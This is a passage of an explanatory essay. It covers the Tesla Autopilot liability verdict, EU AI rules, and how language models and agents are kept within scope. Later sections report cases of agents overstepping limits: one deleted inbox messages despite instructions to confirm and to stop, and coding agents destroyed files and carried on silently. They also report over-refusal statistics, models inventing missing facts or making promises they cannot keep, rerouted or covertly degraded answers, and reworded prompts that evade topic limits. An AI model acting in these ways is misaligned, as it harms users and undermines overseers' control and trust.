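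The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot within its operational design domain (ODD). Cadillac's Super Cruise already had such a limit, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that it must have been feasible because the NTSB recommended one in 2017. Tesla replied that SAE International's guidance left the choice of road to the driver in a Level 2 system. Bloom found enough evidence that permitting use outside the ODD was unreasonably dangerous, because it made drivers more likely to rely on Autopilot where Tesla knew it would probably fail.

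The experts conceded that a location limit would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign at that junction. Bloom held that the plaintiffs needed evidence that Tesla's design was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. They didn't have to show that it was the only factor or rule out these other possibilities.

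Moore also proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced switch-offs. Cummings thought the remedy in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. A stricter lockout may have been more likely to prevent this crash than a location limit, because it would have responded to McGee's repeated inattention.

On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom considered a narrower question, whether it was obvious that a driver couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. A driver can therefore understand an instruction to stay alert and still be wrong about what will happen if they don't.

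### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
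| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

The verdict does not show how much the missing location limit mattered to the jury, which could have found Tesla liable on other grounds. The plaintiffs also faulted Tesla for not monitoring drivers with a camera, not braking automatically for obstacles outside the lane, and giving inadequate warnings.

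Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The law firm WSHB says Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because of evidence about Tesla's marketing, combined with testimony about its design choices and warnings. Two days before the crash, for example, Elon Musk predicted that, probably by the following year, "having a human intervene will decrease safety". There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's statements.

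In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

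A court could reduce or reject the punitive damages even if it upholds the finding of liability. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, calculates the cap from Tesla's share of the compensation, which gives about $128 million. Bloom used the full $129 million of compensation, which puts the cap well above the $200 million awarded. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages because it followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less to blame than the driver. Both briefs rely on Tesla v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case.

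The appeals court could also decide whether the argument about location was sound. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that it was entitled to a new trial if insufficient evidence supported any one of the theories put to the jury.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla's main argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, and Tesla contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was doing that. He had also driven through that junction dozens of times and agreed that on those trips the car had stopped only because he braked. This makes it harder to believe that he was relying on Autopilot to stop.

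McGee's use of the accelerator is a strong answer to the claim about automatic braking but only partly answers the claim about location. Autopilot was still steering, which may have made him feel able to look down. With a location limit he would have had to steer himself, though he might have reached for the phone anyway. Tesla also points out that the car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. As at Williston, the driver passed the sensor's check without looking at the road.

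Tesla also points to industry practice. Of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 limited it by location. The CT6 let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, while Tesla's system followed lane markings with cameras, and drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. Under Florida law, juries must consider the state of the art when the product was made, so that they don't judge a 2019 car by later standards.

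Common practice is useful evidence, but a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not having working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tug companies did not supply them. The speed cap on Card Sound Road, like the one on State Road 24 before the Williston crash, also suggests that Tesla could have limited Autosteer by road type without maps as detailed as Cadillac's.

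Industry practice helps Tesla more under the consumer-expectations test. If almost no car had a location limit, few buyers would have expected one. They might still have expected a certain level of safety without knowing which features would provide it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict will deter makers from developing safety features. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed a location limit, camera monitoring and wider automatic braking because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, even if driver assistance saves lives overall. The Chamber also expects makers to add so many warnings about obvious dangers that people stop reading them. This is plausible given what hospitals found about alert overload.

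How much liability deters useful features depends on which precautions courts require. The Chamber's example of a precaution that could do harm is automatic braking for objects outside the lane, which could make a car brake for a hazard that isn't there and cause the car behind to hit it. It gives no comparable example for location limits. Tesla does argue that a location limit would have denied drivers a system that made them safer on other roads, and denied Tesla data for improving it. But there is no reliable evidence that Autopilot reduced crashes on roads like Card Sound Road.

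The Chamber also warns that juries judge old designs with hindsight. That concern is weaker here because the NTSB had recommended location limits to Tesla two years before the crash. Tesla contends that NHTSA later rejected the NTSB's recommendations.

### The EU AI Act's order of measures

European law ranks design above warnings more explicitly. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and choose measures in this order:

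1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add suitable mitigation and control measures for risks they can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The maker of the pneumonia software tested it only on adults. Under the first step, the maker could test and improve the software on children's X-rays, or have it reject them. Under the second, it could require a specialist to confirm each child's result. Instructions that restrict the software to adults belong to the third step. Article 9 doesn't automatically require the maker to block children's X-rays, because improving the software may reduce the risk more, but the maker can't skip to instructions if a feasible design would remove the danger. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

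A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising and sales statements as well as its instructions. If a provider restricts a use in the manual but promotes it in a video, that use may therefore count as intended.

The Act would not directly settle the case of the steering assistant in the village, because cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules and not under Article 9. But the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

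Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Deployers, who use an AI system in their professional work, have duties of their own. Article 26 requires those using high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious risk, they must inform the provider and suspend use. Someone using a system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so they have none of these duties.

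Under Article 25, a deployer can also take on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must normally give the deployer information and technical access, but it need not hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A written limit therefore shifts some of the burden to the user, even if the system does not block the use.

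### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets out what companies must do, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) covers compensation for people injured by products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

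Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. According to its introductory recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The recitals add that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This rule on warnings is close to comment l, though the directive does not require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

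The directive also treats shared blame differently from Florida law. If a defective product and a third party together cause an injury, the maker is still fully liable to the injured person. If these rules had applied to the Key Largo crash and the court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could have tried to recover part of it from McGee. A court could still reduce or refuse compensation to an injured driver who was at fault. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European injury awards are generally much smaller than American ones.

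The directive also helps injured people prove their claims. A court can order a maker to disclose relevant information, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The same presumption applies when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, so a breach of Article 9 could later help someone win compensation. Access to data was also a problem in the Tesla case. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

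### What makers have reason to do

Whether liability encourages too many blocks or too few depends on how much of the harm makers expect to pay for. Tesla's total bill for the Key Largo crash is about 1.9 times the harm the jury found. But Fortune notes that crash suits against Tesla are often dismissed or settled. If one in ten comparable crashes led to such an award and the rest cost the maker nothing, the maker would pay for about 19 per cent of the harm on average. So makers as a group can pay too little even when a single large verdict looks excessive.

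Makers may also pay too little for wrongful blocks. A block that injures someone can itself be a design defect, for example if a car brakes for a phantom hazard, driving assistance shuts off without the driver noticing, or hospital software delays an urgent drug. But most wrongful blocks only cause delay, inconvenience or financial loss. American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and the EU directive doesn't cover them either. The maker still loses some sales if customers dislike the block.

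The following invented figures show how this can lead to mistakes in both directions. They are averages per use outside the envelope, and assume that the maker pays for a third of any harm and that a block prevents all harm.

| | Mild risk | Serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the user goes on | $90 | $210 |
| Benefit to the user of going on | $150 | $150 |
| Maker's liability if it only warns | $30 | $70 |
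| Maker's lost profit if it blocks | $20 | $80 |
| Cheaper choice for the maker | Block | Warn |
| Better choice for everyone together | Warn | Block |

In the first case, the maker blocks to save itself $10, although users lose more from the block than it prevents in harm. In the second, the maker warns instead of blocking because customers would punish it for blocking. Raising liability would correct the second mistake but make the first more common. Compensating users for losses from wrongful blocks would help with the first, though small individual losses are rarely worth a lawsuit.

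Liability can also discourage makers from experimenting with blocks or keeping records. Because DJI used geofencing for a decade, it would have a hard time arguing that a location limit was impractical. Tesla's record of McGee's 23 strikeouts gave the plaintiffs evidence that his misuse was foreseeable. A cautious lawyer might advise a maker never to try a block it may later remove, and not to record ignored warnings unless it plans to act on them. The EU's presumption against makers that withhold evidence doesn't fully solve this, because a maker can't disclose data it never collected. Regulators can require makers to keep these records, as they already require flight recorders in airliners.

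## Language models asked to work outside their scope

The owner's manual for a steering assistant lists the roads it was meant for, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such list of intended uses, and people ask it about almost anything. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) cites a survey in which a third of American adults reported using chatbots for health questions. Whether a chatbot should answer, answer with a caution or refuse depends largely on the kind of limit the question crosses.

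### A poem, a diagnosis and a virus

A customer might ask a bank's assistant for a birthday poem. The language model behind the assistant can probably write one, but the bank wants it to discuss only banking. This limit concerns permission, and the bank can waive it at any time. Emde and colleagues give several reasons for such limits. Outsiders may use the assistant as a free general chatbot, an embarrassing answer may become news, and a company can hardly test a system that talks about everything. A refusal is only a small inconvenience to the customer, because another chatbot will write the poem.

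A user might describe chest pain to a general chatbot and ask what is wrong. No rule forbids an answer, but the model's competence is limited because it can't examine the user, and it may get the answer wrong. The user bears most of the risk, and a refusal may leave them worse informed than an imperfect answer would. The model can also ask a follow-up question or answer only the part it is sure of.

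A third person asks how to make a virus more contagious. A competent answer would be more dangerous than a poor one. As with a drone flown near an airport, the risk extends to other people, and the user can't accept it on their behalf.

One product may need all three limits. If a customer tells the bank's assistant about chest pain, it should decline to diagnose the problem but still give the emergency number. A topic limit also can't replace a limit against harm. Emde and colleagues mention a meal-planning tool that produced toxic recipes when people entered toxic ingredients, and restricting the tool to recipes would not have prevented this.

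The kind of limit doesn't determine how strict it should be. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify constraints on AI systems by origin (technical, regulatory, institutional or normative) and separately by whether they are hard or soft. In their example of software that drafts care plans, required clinical practice is a hard constraint, while an optional handbook only offers guidance.

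A model can often answer some questions on a topic but not others. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The question is simple arithmetic if the owner states the dog's weight and unanswerable otherwise, so a list of permitted subjects could not separate the two cases.

### Ways of keeping a model in scope

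The easiest way to keep a model within its scope is to put an instruction in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's message. The deployer writes this text and can change it in minutes. But some models follow such instructions poorly. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that prompts alone sometimes produced almost no refusals of out-of-scope questions.

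Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests by rewarding it when it does. Every product built on the model inherits this behavior, so the method suits limits meant to prevent harm better than one bank's restrictions on topics. Sarma (2026) objects in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that such training turns every value into a score to trade against others, so it can't create a boundary that the model treats as absolute.

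A separate filter checks the request, the answer or both, and stops whatever it flags. The developer can update the filter without retraining the main model. Filters usually contain trained models, so they also have thresholds and false alarms.

Abstention, the reject option described earlier, directly addresses the limits of a model's competence by letting it decline to answer. Rerouting sends the request to another model, which may be weaker, more cautious or more specialised, so the user still gets an answer.

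The most drastic method is to remove a capability in training, for example by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. The developer then has less to restrict and doesn't have to detect bad requests. However, the developer can't restore the capability for a vetted researcher without building another model, and related harmless knowledge may be lost too.

### A mathematical bound on off-topic answers

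Most of these methods offer no guarantee. Domain certification, the method from Emde and colleagues that compares a large model with a small guide model, does offer one for topic limits. Let L(y|x) be the probability that the large model gives answer y to prompt x, G(y) the probability that the guide gives the same text, and N the answer's length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The system releases the answer only if

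L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where the designer chooses k. If the large model's probability is higher than this, the system discards the answer. In a single try, the system therefore gives answer y with a probability no greater than the right-hand side. If it may try up to T times, the probability M(y|x) that the whole system gives that answer satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right, because the guide never receives it, so hostile wording can't raise the bound.

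For example, suppose the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a 20-token off-topic answer, and the designer allows a ratio of up to 5 per token. With one try, the bound is (5 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. If the guide instead assigns 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer of the same length, the bound is about 10⁻¹². Both bounds are tiny because any exact sentence is rare, but the second is about 100 trillion times larger.

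Emde and colleagues tested the method on a medical question-answering system. They could keep the bound for every off-topic answer in their test set at or below 10⁻⁵ while rejecting 15 per cent of on-topic answers. On a benchmark of medical research questions, the model scored 73.4 per cent without restrictions, 66.7 per cent with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 per cent with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, because the system rejected more correct answers as the bound tightened.

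The bound a service needs depends on its traffic. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 300 million a year, and Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a company that can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. But the bound applies to each possible answer separately. If a million different off-topic answers each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service could give about 300,000 of them a year. Adding up the bounds for all off-topic answers would limit the total probability, but nobody can list them all.

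The guide also evaluates an answer without the question. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to when a tax report is due, so a tax assistant might also give it to someone asking how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the word "shower" appears in the text the guide evaluates.

### How often models stay on topic

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to turn language models into 21 specialised assistants, including one for a bank. It tested each assistant with questions within its role, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and versions of those exam questions reworded to look relevant. The table gives the English-language test results for seven of the models.

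| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

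The two best models were already close to solving the problem in 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. But deployers often choose smaller models to save money, and those did much worse.

Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal into one score that weights them equally. GPT-4o mini scores 77 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 60. A bank might reasonably prefer Haiku, because when a limit only concerns topics, refusing proper questions does more harm than answering improper ones. Suppose 98 of every 100 requests are about banking. GPT-4o mini would refuse the two improper requests but also about 35 proper ones, while Haiku would refuse almost nobody but would answer some off-topic requests, such as homework questions.

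The test by Lei and colleagues includes no harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether an assistant that answers forbidden but harmless questions has weak safeguards elsewhere. They would object that such an assistant has lost control, and that this is a sign of weakness in its other safeguards. But a developer may well have trained a model extensively to refuse dangerous requests and hardly at all to refuse algebra questions.

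When the researchers followed each question with a reminder to return to the system prompt, Llama 3.3 refused 85 per cent of the reworded questions, up from 4 per cent, and still accepted 98 per cent of the proper ones. In Hindi, the same reminder cut Mistral's acceptance of proper questions from 67 to 19 per cent. A deployer therefore has to test such a reminder in every language its customers use.

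Lei and colleagues also report that models that reason at length before answering refuse fewer off-topic questions. This was true on average for the Qwen-3 family, but of the seven sizes they tested in English with and without reasoning, five scored worse with reasoning and two scored much better.

### Recognising a question with no good answer

A model can't stay on topic without comparing the question with written instructions, but respecting a limit of competence requires it to detect that it lacks something it needs, such as the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that were unanswerable because they left out necessary facts, rested on false premises or had no known answer. They counted a plain "I don't know", a request for clarification or a partial answer as an abstention.

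Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on MediQ, a medical set. Larger versions of the same model did hardly better. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than their counterparts without it. They often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts. Models generally didn't abstain too often on answerable questions, so over-refusal was the smaller problem in this test.

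*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models contain internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not use it to abstain when the problem is unsolvable. If so, developers may be able to improve abstention by training models to use this information.

All of these models are now at least a year old, and a newer test suggests considerable progress in handling one limit of competence. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines requests for things like reminders and callbacks, which a chatbot may have no way to deliver. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, made promises they couldn't keep in 45.9 per cent of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, and in 1.7 per cent when the prompt described what it could do. It didn't refuse such requests when it had a scheduler. However, GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies, so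 its true rates may be higher. It is also easier for a model to notice that it has no scheduler than to notice that a symptom is missing.

### Disclaimers and referrals

When a general chatbot answers a medical question, its warning is usually either a disclaimer about the model ("I am not a doctor") or a referral for the user ("see a doctor"). Researchers who count only one of these reach very different conclusions depending on which one they count.

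In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted only disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for 2022 models to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the later decline was measured across models from several developers.

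They report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 69 per cent of chest X-rays, and the four 2025 models average about 10 per cent across the three kinds of image.

Language models still often refer users with health questions to professionals. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim et al., 2026), four models were sent 227 real patient questions in July 2025, and 97 per cent of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily et al., 2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. By an automated count, 85 per cent contained a referral and 11 per cent a disclaimer. The referral count may be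 somewhat high, since human coders found referrals in 74 per cent of a sample where the software found them in 85 per cent.

Developers seem to have kept the referral, the part of the warning that tells people what to do. When the question came from a patient, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included a referral in every answer but never a disclaimer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave referrals in 96 per cent of answers and disclaimers in 3 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus still gave patients a disclaimer in 91 per cent of its answers.

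Referring users to a professional in nearly every answer doesn't help them decide when to see one. Reis and colleagues judged that online advice was enough at first for about a third of their questions, but three of the four models usually recommended seeing a professional for those too. The models did advise urgent care more often for urgent cases, so the useful information was in how strongly they worded the referral.

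Disclaimers don't reliably track risk either. Sharma and colleagues found more of them on images that showed serious disease, but across all years they appeared in 12.6 per cent of answers about mental health and only 2.5 per cent of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be dangerous. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of text answers about back pain but 28 per cent of answers that involved images. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, found almost no linear relationship between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have been a poor guide to danger for users.

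### Whether the cautions work

There is little evidence about what people do after reading a chatbot's disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common complaints. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The study can't isolate the disclaimers' effect because their wording varied, the answers also differed in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw the answers in the same order.

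The study shows that people partly detect bad advice without help. Between 62 and 87 per cent of participants agreed that the accurate answers were accurate, while 11 to 36 per cent said the same of the inaccurate ones. The researchers labelled the answers themselves, without a clinician's review.

A warning can also change how someone reads an answer without changing what they do. *Safety Nudges* describes a participant who, while troubleshooting equipment, received a warning that the chatbot's percentages were more precise than it could justify. The participant asked where the percentages came from, and the chatbot replied that it had not measured them. In a separate conversation, the same participant received warnings about personalised investment advice, then named a sum and asked for an exact day-by-day trading plan.

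General instructions to be sceptical do no better. *Interacting with fallible AI* tested an instruction to distrust and check every piece of AI advice, and the instruction helped in one of four experiments. The technical warning may have worked because it pointed to specific numbers the user could question.

None of these studies tracked whether people went to a doctor. Claims that disclaimers protect patients, or that they are useless, rest mainly on what people say they would do.

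### OpenAI's safe completions

Developers have also moved away from outright refusal for some requests that could cause harm. OpenAI changed its training in this way with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers can be used innocently or harmfully. Someone who asks about igniting fireworks may be planning a licensed display or an attack, and the model can't tell which.

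The new training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the final stage of training, each response earns a reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way of reaching the user's goal.

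Multiplying h by s penalises over-refusal as well as dangerous help. For example, using invented scores, a complete set of ignition instructions with h = 1 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 also gets 0.1. A general explanation of the safety rules and where to find a licensed operator, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, gets 0.6.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The old test was roughly whether the user was asking for instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would meaningfully lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe in broad terms how thieves commonly steal cars. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

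In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using prompts from a set of about 9,000 based on real ChatGPT traffic. The new version was safer on dual-use questions and about equally safe on innocent and malicious ones. Among its safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for innocent and dual-use questions and by more than a point, on a scale from 1 to 4, for malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious questions comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety education 2. The paper also reports that the new version's remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

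This approach suits limits meant to prevent harm. It is less useful for limits of competence, because the safety score measures compliance with a content policy, and a confident but wrong diagnosis could comply fully.

### Anthropic's rerouting

Anthropic chose a different partial block for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its safeguards flag a request on certain topics, such as cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to *Behold Mythos!*, separate classifiers flag the requests, and the system can refuse instead of rerouting them and tells users when the weaker model is responding. Anthropic can also lift some of the safeguards for selected users, and it has done so for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers by giving them Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model.

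Anthropic said it had set the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. Silicon Canals reported that the safeguards rerouted routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. Anthropic expected mistaken triggers to become rarer with further testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

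The 5 per cent figure covers both justified triggers and false alarms. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 4 per cent of sessions, and one session in a thousand is dangerous. Even if they catch every dangerous session, 39 out of 40 triggers are false alarms. Under the decision rule given earlier, blocking is then better than silence only if the harm is more than 39 times the benefit lost to a false alarm. Rerouting makes this condition much easier to meet, because a wrongly flagged user loses only the difference between two good models. That difference is close to nothing for a biology student's question about mitochondria, but larger for difficult vaccine research.

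One of Fable 5's safeguards was originally hidden from users. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by mkotlikov, cites Anthropic's documentation, which described limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. The model gave worse help with these requests instead of refusing them or passing them on. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the target as suspected distillation, or training another model on Fable's answers, and reports that researchers objected because hidden degradation could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and made the rerouting visible for suspected distillation.

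Hidden limits are hard to defend whether one favors warnings or blocks. A researcher can use another tool after a refusal or check the result after a warning, but one who unknowingly receives deliberately weakened help may publish a wrong finding. WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe. That is a reason not to explain exactly what triggered a safeguard, but the user can still learn that one was triggered.

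### A patient with no doctor

Developers have mostly chosen to have their models answer medical questions and add a referral. Refusals have become very rare, at least in tests. Flathers and colleagues asked 29 models to rate lists of possible treatments for described patients, and only one of 19,836 requests ended without ratings. In that case, Claude Fable 5 declined to rate medicines for a patient with panic disorder.

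The case for answering is strongest when the user can't follow the referral and, like the nurse in the remote clinic, has no better source of help. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Suppose someone has chest pain and the nearest clinic is a day's journey away. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the person will guess, search the web or ask a neighbour.

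A simple model shows how much this matters. Let u be the chance that the user does the right thing without the chatbot's answer, and a the chance that the answer is right. Users accept right advice with probability r and wrong advice with probability w, and otherwise fall back on what they would have done anyway. Answering then beats refusing when

a × r × (1 − u) > (1 − a) × w × u.

The left side is the chance that good advice corrects a mistake, and the right side is the chance that bad advice causes one. In Denecke and Gabarron's chest-pain examples, about 83 per cent of people agreed with the accurate answers and 27 per cent with the inaccurate one. If people acted accordingly and would do the right thing half the time on their own, the chatbot would only need to be right about a quarter of the time. If the user could easily phone a doctor, so that u was 0.95, it would need to be right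 86 per cent of the time. Whether an answer is worth giving therefore depends partly on what the user would do without it.

The model treats all mistakes as equally bad, although false reassurance during a heart attack may be fatal and an unnecessary day's journey is only a nuisance. It also assumes that users are no worse at spotting bad advice when they would have chosen well by themselves than when they would have chosen badly. Refusal is easier to justify when a wrong answer does irreversible damage and the user cannot check it, as with a drug dose for a small child.

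Even when a user lives far from a doctor, a chatbot can decline to give a dose and still help. It can list the symptoms that justify the journey, ask for missing facts, and say what it can't judge without an examination. "Consult a professional" is poor advice for someone who would have done so if they could, so the chatbot should give advice they can act on, such as "Travel today if the pain spreads to your arm or you become short of breath."

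Models already withhold details from patients, though not always openly. Flathers and colleagues gave models the same cases written in the style of a clinician, a relative or a patient. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models included a dose in 80 of 211 mentions of antipsychotics when the prompt read like a clinician's, but in 4 of 82 when it read like a relative's or patient's. Leaving out the dose is sensible if the patient can't get the drug without a prescriber.

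Leaving out a treatment altogether is harder to justify. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine the American drug regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about treatment, the models recommended it in 92 per cent of answers to clinicians but only 18 per cent of answers to patients. When they asked specifically about medicines, the figure for patients rose to 79 per cent. A patient with a doctor will probably hear about the drug at an appointment, but someone without one has to know to ask about medicines, because the answer doesn't show that anything is missing.

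A chatbot can't verify a user's claim to have no doctor, but it hardly needs to when the user is asking about their own chest pain, because a false claim would mainly endanger the user.

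## AI agents and permission to act

Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot still has time to doubt it. An AI agent can act on its own mistake immediately, so a warning that appears as it acts may come too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

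The user may also be absent. People give agents long tasks so that they can do something else, and when an agent works overnight, nobody is there to read its warnings.

The agent itself may cross the limit. In the village, the driver chose to use the steering assistant on an unsuitable road, but an employee who asks an agent to sort some files has done nothing wrong, even if the agent deletes them. Blocking the agent also restricts the employee far less than a hard limit restricts a pilot, because the employee can usually delete the files by hand. The objection from autonomy is therefore weak here, and the choice between enforcing the limit and warning the user depends mainly on the drawbacks and mistakes of each.

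*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The harm was unrecoverable in 40 per cent of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from it. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of the reports that described its reaction. People rarely publish reports about agents that worked properly, so these figures show how agents fail but not how often.

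### A database that needs tidying

Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy the company's customer database, then goes into a meeting. The agent finds 1,200 records that look like duplicates or belong to inactive customers, and writes a script to delete them. But 300 of the records belong to customers whose products are still under guarantee.

The company could have required the agent to ask permission before each action. It could have given the agent a login that can read records but not delete them. Or it could have relied on the agent to realise that "tidy" might not mean "delete".

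| | Permission prompt | Technical restriction | Agent's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The employee, just before the action | Whoever set up the login, in advance | The model, as its developer trained it |
| What happens to the deletion | It waits until the meeting ends | The database rejects it | The agent asks first, or deletes the records |
| Main cost | Attention and delay | Setting it up, and useful work that it prevents | Very little until the agent makes a mistake |
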